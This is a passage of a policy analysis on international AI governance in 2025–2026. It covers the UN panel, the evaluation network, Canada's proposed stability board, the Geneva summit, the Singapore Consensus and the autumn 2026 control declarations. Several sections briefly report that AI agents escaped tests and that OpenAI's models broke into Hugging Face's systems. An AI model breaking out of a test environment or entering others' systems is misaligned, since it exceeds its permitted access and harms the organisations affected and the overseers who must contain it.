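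The panel also has a much wider remit, and its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Two of its findings are directly relevant to middle powers. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel also concludes that the divide between countries depends on their capacity to influence AI development as well as their access to the technology. Both findings give governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America a reason to take the panel's work seriously, which they may not have with a report limited to frontier risks.

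The trade-off is that the panel has less room to cover dangerous models in detail and depends on the UN, whose members are divided. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has mandated only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to the first session and took part only at working level.

The two assessments agree on most of the main risks and on the lack of good ways to measure and reduce them. This agreement is reassuring, although the two bodies aren't fully independent because Bengio leads both. His leadership also gives Canada more visibility than influence, because he does not speak for the Canadian government in either role.

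### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

Scientific reports depend on tests, and governments formed a network to improve those tests. Leaders in Seoul proposed it in May 2024, and the United States convened its first meeting that November. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the ten initial members wanted a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and ways to reduce them. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

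The members ran several joint tests in 2024 and 2025, first on a single open model and then across several languages and on AI agents. They found, for instance, that a model's safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and that automated graders did not always agree with human ones. The tests were meant to make the institutes' methods comparable, not to judge whether a model was safe to release.

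In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator, and its AI minister described the network's purpose as building the trust people need before they adopt AI. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

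American politics probably contributed to the name change. As Shamir and Khullar noted, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names by June 2025. The network's old name no longer matched those of its two best-equipped members, and a title about measurement was easier for the Trump administration to accept. The United States stayed in the network, but losing the word "safety" was a real concession for anyone trying to establish a norm, because the new name describes the testing of models without giving its purpose. Canada's institute has kept "safety" in its title.

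Members continued the work under the new name and met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out the most a model can do, keep logs and track down errors. The guide builds on an existing NIST publication, so American technical work still shapes the common method even though Britain coordinates the group.

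Canada's institute contributed a paper arguing that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods but withhold material that could help attackers, such as data on chemical weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Keeping test material private also keeps it out of the data used to train later models. The contribution is modest, but evaluators anywhere can use it, and it addresses the complaint that outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety claims.

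Canada works most closely with Britain. The two governments renewed their institutes' partnership in October 2026 and plan to share information about frontier risks, develop compatible security standards and use the Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports. Much of this is still tentative. More than two years after they first agreed to work together, the partners will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

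### The G7 presidency and the Davos speech

Canada had its best diplomatic opportunity in 2025, when it chaired the G7. The first full edition of Bengio's report was five months old when the leaders met in Alberta that June. Five of the seven countries already belonged to the institute network, and the other two, Germany and Italy, were represented through the EU. Yet the leaders said little about frontier safety. Their AI statement led to a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help small businesses adopt it. According to an article in Lawfare, the G7's language on AI was enthusiastic at first, then grew more concerned about safety, and has now returned to emphasizing prosperity.

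Shamir and Khullar thought the G7 could have agreed on joint research into dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by companies, and shared intelligence about AI-enabled attacks. None of these would have required a treaty. Prime Minister Mark Carney had reasons for caution, since he was hosting Trump during a trade dispute and the leaders also had wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to discuss. But because Canada never raised the subject as chair, it could not learn how much the other members would have accepted. It left the safety work to a side agreement with Britain, which linked their institutes and included a memorandum of understanding with Cohere.

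Carney returned to the role of middle powers in his speech at Davos in January 2026. He argued that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers should act together, because great powers could coerce them one at a time. He spoke only briefly about AI, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). This was an argument for independence from foreign suppliers. The speech did not commit Canada to promoting safety, since a country could achieve that independence by building its own models with no more care than anyone else.

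### A coalition without leverage

In June 2026, days after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the new edition of the report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the meeting but does not name most of the speakers. Several wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies separate from both Washington and Beijing.

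One adviser said that the Davos speech had seen little meaningful follow-up. The adviser also thought that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have "the right chips" (apparently meaning bargaining chips) to make such a demand. The adviser saw this as the reason to build a coalition, since several countries together might have the leverage that Canada lacks.

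More members would add leverage only if they controlled something that American developers want and were willing to withhold it. Another speaker pointed to support from people working on frontier models. Those the speaker had met on a recent trip to California were worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", partly because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. Worried employees can make a company more receptive to outside pressure, but the evidence here is one visitor's impression.

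Carney himself reportedly took a different line at the G7 summit in Évian that same week, agreeing that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI. A government can support both an American-led group and a middle-power one, but it is hard to recruit members for the second while endorsing the first.

### The missing law at home

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, makes a more basic objection. Canada presents itself as central to a middle-power alternative to the AI race, yet it arrived at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 without a working AI law. Its main attempt, Bill C-27, which covered both privacy and AI, died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. The think tank blames years of controversy partly on consultations that industry dominated and that left out workers and civil society. It also cites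 a poll in which 85% of Canadians wanted AI to be regulated, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

Canada has little power over how frontier models are trained, because companies train them elsewhere, and Ottawa could argue that a Canadian law would therefore do little about the gravest risks. But Canada could set conditions for selling those models to Canadians or to its own government. It could also require Cohere to meet the standard that Canadian diplomats recommend to others. The think tank points out that governments could already apply their procurement, competition and consumer protection laws to AI. A country that had used these powers could offer its experience as a model and show other governments that the rules had not driven companies away.

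The think tank also explains why this is difficult, citing a study that found ten American technology lobby groups had made 260 complaints to US trade negotiators about digital rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the most frequent targets. A government that depends heavily on trade with the United States may find it safer to fund research and sign declarations than to regulate American firms. When Solomon was asked about Canadian leadership in September 2026, he did mention proposed rules on AI chatbots, which suggests the government recognises the gap.

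### A stability board for AI

Canada became much more active after the AI security incidents of July 2026. Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, one of that autumn's joint declarations. Carney also proposed a "technology stability" board. Solomon talked with other governments about setting up a new organisation, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

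The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board after the financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. It cannot compel anyone, but its members, which include the United States and China, have regulators that can legally require banks to follow its recommendations. An AI version would have far fewer regulators to coordinate, but it could still collect information about incidents, warn governments of shared weaknesses, and take responsibility for acting on the findings of Bengio's report.

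At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China, in November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", citing dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, as Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) reported. He had met Xi Jinping the day before and reportedly proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. According to Canada's account of the meeting, the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the account gives no mechanism or timetable.

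Canada also signed the Paris Call that month, as did Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). On 3 December Solomon said that countries needed to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The G20 is the obvious place to try, because it founded the Financial Stability Board at a London summit in 2009, both great powers belong to it, and Britain, which takes over its presidency in 2027, has promised to put AI at the centre of the agenda.

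## What can Switzerland and Singapore offer as hosts on speaking terms with both Washington and Beijing?

Switzerland and Singapore both talk regularly with the United States and China. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, while Singapore cooperates closely with the American armed forces but also depends on trade with China. Supporters of their role claim that a host outside the main rivalry can bring Washington and Beijing together when an ally of one cannot. Canada, for example, is an American ally, and its proposed technology stability board would need both great powers as members.

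The earlier summits don't fit this claim very well. Britain, South Korea and France are all American allies, yet the United States and China both signed at Bletchley and accepted South Korea's APEC initiative, and China signed in Paris. The best evidence for the claim is that China signed nothing in Seoul.

A neutral host may be more useful when the meeting is small and neither side wants to travel to the other's capital. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement.

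### The plan for June 2027

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in February 2026 that Switzerland would host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The summit will be held on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

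Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM, sets out two priorities for the summit in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). They are to use AI to drive prosperity and progress for everyone, and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The organisers say the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments. In the months before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can attend a series of consultations called Road to Geneva.

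The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The delegate coordinates preparations across several ministries, recruits senior participants and helps decide what the summit should produce. The choice suits a country that wants rivals to trust it, because American and Chinese physicists work on the same experiments at CERN. But scientific cooperation has political limits. During Gianotti's term, CERN's member states ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

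Sponsors will help pay for the summit, whose main event is expected to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that their money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". This rule matters because the companies with the most money to spend on an AI summit include those whose conduct is under discussion, and it doesn't bar frontier developers from becoming sponsors.

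The second priority refers to the safe *use* of AI, and that wording could become a problem. France took a similar approach when it argued for regulating applications but not models. The Swiss government announced the priority on 12 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Taken literally, the priority would not cover incidents of that kind.

The government also seems to have softened its aims. When BAKOM first explained in June 2025 why Switzerland wanted to host, it said a summit would let the country highlight the importance of international law and fundamental rights in developing AI. The priorities announced 14 months later mention neither. Swiss officials may think the word "trustworthy" covers both, and it is easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

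Expectations inside Switzerland are modest. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises a round table whose participants thought that, since the country could not compete on scale, its advantage lay in being a trusted convener and in practical governance. They wanted tools that would stay useful after the summit. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, also recommended tangible results and small, steady steps.

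### Geneva and the UN Global Dialogue

Geneva is home to the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), its human rights office and the World Health Organization. Most governments already have diplomats there, so a poor country can follow technical work on AI without flying in a delegation for each meeting. The ITU also holds its annual AI for Good summit there, with the Swiss government as co-convener.

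In July 2026 Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025 to let governments exchange practices and look for common approaches, but the Dialogue cannot make rules. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations. Switzerland provided the venue, but the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting.

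China and the United States both attended, but sent officials of different rank. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records three proposals from China's industry minister: equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more cooperation on open-source models, and common governance built on broad consensus. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), China's ambassador in Geneva added that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The White House adviser who spoke for the United States talked about adoption and growth and urged governments to treat industry as a full partner.

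The meeting was badly suited to negotiation. Ministers had three minutes each, after which the organisers switched off the microphone. António Guterres opened by calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. The co-chairs' summary, quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, identifies four areas of "emerging convergence":

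- AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

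Hardly any government would object to these statements, and none of them takes up Guterres's request about frontier systems. But the Dialogue was a first meeting, and Tanner and colleagues report that some specialists who discussed it later that month saw it as the first real chance for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. South Korea's UN ambassador will co-chair the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which ends about seven weeks before the Swiss summit begins.

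### What Rösti asked for

The Swiss minister responsible for communications, Albert Rösti, also spoke at the Dialogue, on behalf of about forty states. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he asked for AI governance centred on people and firmly based on human rights. He wanted companies, researchers and campaigners to take a genuine part in the process, and he told the UN to set an example in its own practices. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He didn't call for tests of frontier models or limits on what developers may build.

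Rösti was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 countries that promotes human rights on the internet and that Switzerland chaired in 2026. China has never belonged to it. The United States left in February 2026, when it notified Switzerland of its departure, according to the Freedom Online Coalition. A memorandum from President Trump, printed in the Federal Register (2026), had listed the coalition among dozens of bodies the United States was to leave.

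So Switzerland's most visible intervention at the Dialogue was on behalf of a group that included neither great power. The speech also clearly promoted a norm, and by condemning arbitrary surveillance it criticised practices for which China is well known. Switzerland had good reasons to take that position, but a year later it will be asking to be trusted as a neutral host. Chinese officials may not hold the speech against it, because permanently neutral states have long criticised others over human rights. The American withdrawal is more discouraging. Washington left a coalition of mostly friendly democracies while Switzerland was chairing it, so a Swiss chair is clearly not enough to keep the United States involved.

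### The treaty drafted under a Swiss chair

Switzerland has achieved more at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. A Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, chaired the committee that drafted the council's convention on AI. Governments adopted it in May 2024, and it is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject.

Countries that join must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy when an AI system seriously affects their rights. They also need a system for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and they must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each country reports to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss its record but cannot fine it.

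The treaty is weaker on frontier AI. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. The United States had pressed for a treaty limited to public bodies, and this compromise kept it in the negotiations. A government could therefore join and still regulate its AI developers fairly lightly.

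The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems that nobody can use yet is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Whether the treaty would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in depends on how a government reads that exception. The treaty sets no danger thresholds and has no rule on when a developer should stop.

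The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The 11 were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China and India did not take part, nor did any other country in South Asia, South-East Asia or Africa, so governments representing most of the world's population had no say in the text. They can apply to join once the treaty is in force, but only by accepting the text as others wrote it.

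The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, in September 2024 (Eunews (2024)). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Switzerland in March. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe.

Countries that sign the Council of Europe's AI convention aren't bound by it until they ratify it. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification, so the treaty probably still lacked the required five ratifications in mid-2026. The same list shows that Canada, Israel and Japan had signed but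 not ratified. Switzerland had not ratified by then either, because it wanted to amend its laws first.

American ratification looks unlikely. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but Michael Kratsios of the White House said in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

The treaty is mixed evidence of what Swiss diplomacy can achieve. Schneider's committee produced binding law on a subject where almost every other text is voluntary, and it kept the United States in the negotiations until the end. But it worked without China, in an organisation built around European ideas of human rights. The negotiations therefore provide little evidence about whether a Swiss chair could get both great powers to agree on anything.

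### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore came closer to that by inviting scientists instead of governments. It already had official channels on AI with both countries: a working group on AI governance with the United States, set up in 2023, and a digital policy dialogue with China, set up in 2024. In April 2025, a large machine learning conference, ICLR, brought thousands of researchers to the city. The government used the occasion to hold a one-day meeting on AI safety for more than 100 of them, from 11 countries.

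The participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped plan the meeting, told *Wired* that Singapore gets along with both East and West. He thought Singapore also had a strong interest in getting the countries likely to build human-level AI to talk to each other, since it would not build such systems itself.

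The result was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published on 8 May 2025. It divides the open technical problems into three groups:

| Group | Question | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | How dangerous is a system? | Better tests for dangerous capabilities, more exact measurement, secure ways to give outside testers access |
| Development | How can engineers build a system that does what people intend? | Specifying goals properly, resisting attacks, proving that a system has certain properties |
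| Control | What can people do once a system is running? | Monitoring, ways to intervene or shut it down, tracking how models spread |

The three groups are meant to work as layers. If developers fail to make a model trustworthy, testers may still catch the fault, and if testers miss it, operators may still contain the damage.

Several choices made agreement easier. The eight-member planning committee included Tsinghua professors Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, alongside Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others from North America and Singapore, so Chinese researchers helped write the text from the beginning. The committee started from the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of research problems, circulated a draft, and revised it after written comments and discussion at the meeting. The text covers research, not policy, so nobody had to say which country should slow down or what companies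 should be forbidden to build.

The document also explains why rivals might cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying. The scientists thought the same reasoning applied to some AI research, including methods for evaluating risk and verifying what a developer has done. A company gains little by keeping these methods to itself, and a disaster caused by a competitor's model hurts everyone. The comparison is limited because some safety research also makes models more capable or reveals how they work, which gives companies and governments reasons to keep it secret.

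Singapore's own institute worked on part of the agenda. In 2025 it led the international network's joint test of safeguards in ten languages. In a later exercise, it led the tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, while Britain led the tests on cyber attacks. In January 2026 Singapore's government published a framework for companies that use AI agents, with advice on limiting what an agent can do and keeping people responsible for it.

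This is useful work on the problems the scientists had listed, but China doesn't belong to the network that ran the tests. Chinese researchers had helped choose the priorities in April, but by the summer the official testing was going ahead without their government. There is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have funded joint research based on the consensus. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two countries might even split over technical standards for AI agents.

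### Does neutrality lead to weak texts?

Critics argue that neutral hosts secure attendance by accepting weak texts, because a host that depends on staying friendly with both sides will leave out whatever either one dislikes. The UN Dialogue's four areas of convergence fit this description, as does the New Delhi Declaration. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, more than 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, which called for "industry-led voluntary measures".

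The critics are right about the texts but probably wrong about the cause. The American ally that negotiated the APEC initiative included no more about dangerous models than the UN co-chairs did. Both great powers had to accept all of these texts, wherever the meeting was held. The Council of Europe could write a binding treaty partly because China wasn't there, and the treaty is weakest on the point the United States insisted on. The Singapore Consensus is detailed because no government had to sign it.

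If that is right, Switzerland would do better to use its neutrality for something narrower than a leaders' declaration. Specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on a specific issue. They suggested cooperating on responses to incidents that involve models anyone can download, and on reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system.

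Evaluation methods are another candidate. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and capacity for testing models. The institute network, which includes the United States, completed its first guide to good practice the same month. Gianotti could ask the academy and the network to compare their methods during the Road to Geneva meetings and publish a short list that both accept. Governments that want to go further could sign a separate text, as Chatham House suggested France might have done at Évian.

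Any initiative the summit starts will need an organization to look after it once the United Arab Emirates takes over as host in 2028. The OECD does this for Japan's Hiroshima code, but China isn't a member. The United States and China both belong to the ITU, which has its headquarters near the summit venue in Geneva.

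## What did the joint declarations of autumn 2026 ask for, and who signed?

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, two groups of leaders published declarations without waiting for the Geneva summit. Twenty countries and the European Commission launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by nine countries and by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. The Call for Control makes stronger demands, but some of the companies whose conduct is at issue signed the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China signed either text.

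### How Norway and Finland found their signatories

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the Call for Control. Warnings from inside the AI companies seem to have influenced them at least as much as the incidents in July. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down and had Sam Altman's full support, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

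Støre recruited at least one signatory by text message. He told The Wall Street Journal that Mark Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The Journal's article, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes a small club of leaders who thought Washington was reluctant to deal with the risks. Norway and Finland had never hosted a summit in the Bletchley series, but they acted as norm entrepreneurs by circulating a text and lobbying other governments to sign it.

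The leaders asked for less than Amodei had. They noted warnings that AI could develop too fast for anyone to manage, but did not ask companies to slow down.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes one demand of each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access to assess risks".
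- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and report serious safety incidents to one another. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

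The demands depend on one another. Governments can meet about a dangerous model only if they know it exists, so they need either a test result or an incident report. They also need to have agreed on thresholds for what counts as dangerous. In 2024, ministers in Seoul promised to work on these thresholds but never finished, and the Call doesn't set any.

The word "mandatory" is puzzling in a request to companies, because only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), says that they urged binding safety measures. That is a fair reading of their intention, but the text does not say who would make the measures binding.

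Norwegian news reports also made the proposed institution sound tougher than it is by saying it would summon states that cross the agreed limits. Under the actual text, the institution would convene states once a threshold has been crossed, which could simply mean an emergency meeting about one company's model.

### Twenty countries, 21 or 22?

The launch list has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the other 21 are leaders of 20 countries, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. The countries are: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives a total of 22 leaders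 from 20 countries.

A day later, when the Dutch government published the text, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) used the same figure. The correct number at the launch is 20. The journalists more likely subtracted the Commission from 22 and overlooked Finland's second signature than counted a new country that had joined overnight. The Call was open to others, but Norway's public broadcaster still counted 22 leaders on 28 September.

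Britain, South Korea, France and India, which have hosted summits in the Bletchley series, did not sign, and neither did Switzerland, which will host the next one. France's absence stood out because it was due to bring the same incidents before the UN Security Council two days later, and Le Monde Informatique mentioned the absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Singapore signed, although it usually avoids positions that might distance it from either great power.

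### Who signed the Paris Call

Around 50 people joined President Macron's meeting on 9 November, many of them by video. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part but did not sign. Press reports generally put the signatories at six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government puts them at nine countries and nine companies.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
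|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Not listed |

The Canadian list is older. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and "being updated". The versions of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) published by the Élysée and the Government of the Netherlands both include verification among the subjects on which the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version does not, so Ottawa probably posted a slightly earlier draft. Stanciuc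 still reported six countries about nine hours after the Dutch list appeared, and other writers have repeated the figure.

The better count of countries is therefore nine. The number of companies is less certain because nobody has explained why Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, disappeared from the list when Japan's government joined. The company may have withdrawn, or Dutch officials may have left it out by mistake.

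Only five of the nine countries that signed the Paris text had backed the Call for Control at its launch in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany and the European Commission had also backed the Call but did not sign the Paris text.

The Paris Call also had fewer signatories among the leading developers than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese company signed this time. Hugging Face signed the Paris Call four months after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

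In early December, Google and Nvidia did join Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in endorsing a different document, the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles for "responsible development" came out of a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them.

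### Where the Paris Call is weaker and where it goes further

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Mandatory testing before release; evaluators get enough access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a mechanism would help |
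| International institution | UN members explore creating one | None proposed |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments commit to secure, confidential channels |
| Test results | Not mentioned | Signatories publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who answers for large-scale damage |

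The Paris Call is weakest on outside testing. It commits developers to support evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", in a sentence already qualified by "where appropriate". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could keep this promise without changing anything.

In another, much firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by competent national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties. This promise has force only where such standards exist. California and the EU have the most developed rules on safety frameworks, but a lawyer could question whether California or the EU's AI Office counts as a national authority.

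The Paris text describes incidents more fully than the Call for Control but commits governments to less. It covers cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm, so it would include some near misses. The Call for Control mentions only "serious safety incidents", but it asks governments directly to share reports of them.

The Paris Call's most useful addition is its shutdown clause, which says developers must be able to stop models within their control, "including during training and internal use". A rule that only required testing before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The clause doesn't cover copies that other people have already downloaded. For those, the signatories only acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards, and say they want to keep the benefits of open models.

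The Paris Call also differs from the promise companies made in Seoul to stop a model. It requires a way to shut the model down but does not say when a company must use it.

Governments can implement the whistleblower clause without help from the United States or China. It would protect employees and others who have reasonable grounds to raise concerns about systemic risks, and Hubinger's warning shows why governments might want to hear from them. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where a Dutch or Norwegian reporting channel offers them little protection from their employers. Britain's signature matters more for this clause because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although Google did not sign.

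The two declarations probably differ in tone because governments wrote the September one about companies but needed companies to sign the November one. A developer's lawyers would likely have asked for words such as "where appropriate". In return, OpenAI and Anthropic signed commitments on shutdown and disclosure that people can now hold them to.

### "Not the rules themselves"

Critics in both Norway and France thought the declarations would change little. For *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, Eriksen (2026) interviewed two Norwegian professors about the Call for Control. Morten Goodwin, who works on AI at the University of Agder, said that the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature does not determine what an American company develops. He accepted that such appeals might help in the long run, but thought the race was happening now and that Europe also needed to innovate more.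 Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, called the text a promise to make rules, "not the rules themselves", and pointed out that there was no treaty, obligation or possible sanction.

In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination, but said the situation required practical solutions. He was responding on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.

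The French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the Paris Call was too weak to be effective. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. None of the signatories seems to have answered CeSIA publicly.

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, came closest to a reply on the day the Call for Control appeared. Asked what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded that it changes little. But he argued that when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier, other governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have. Støre accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

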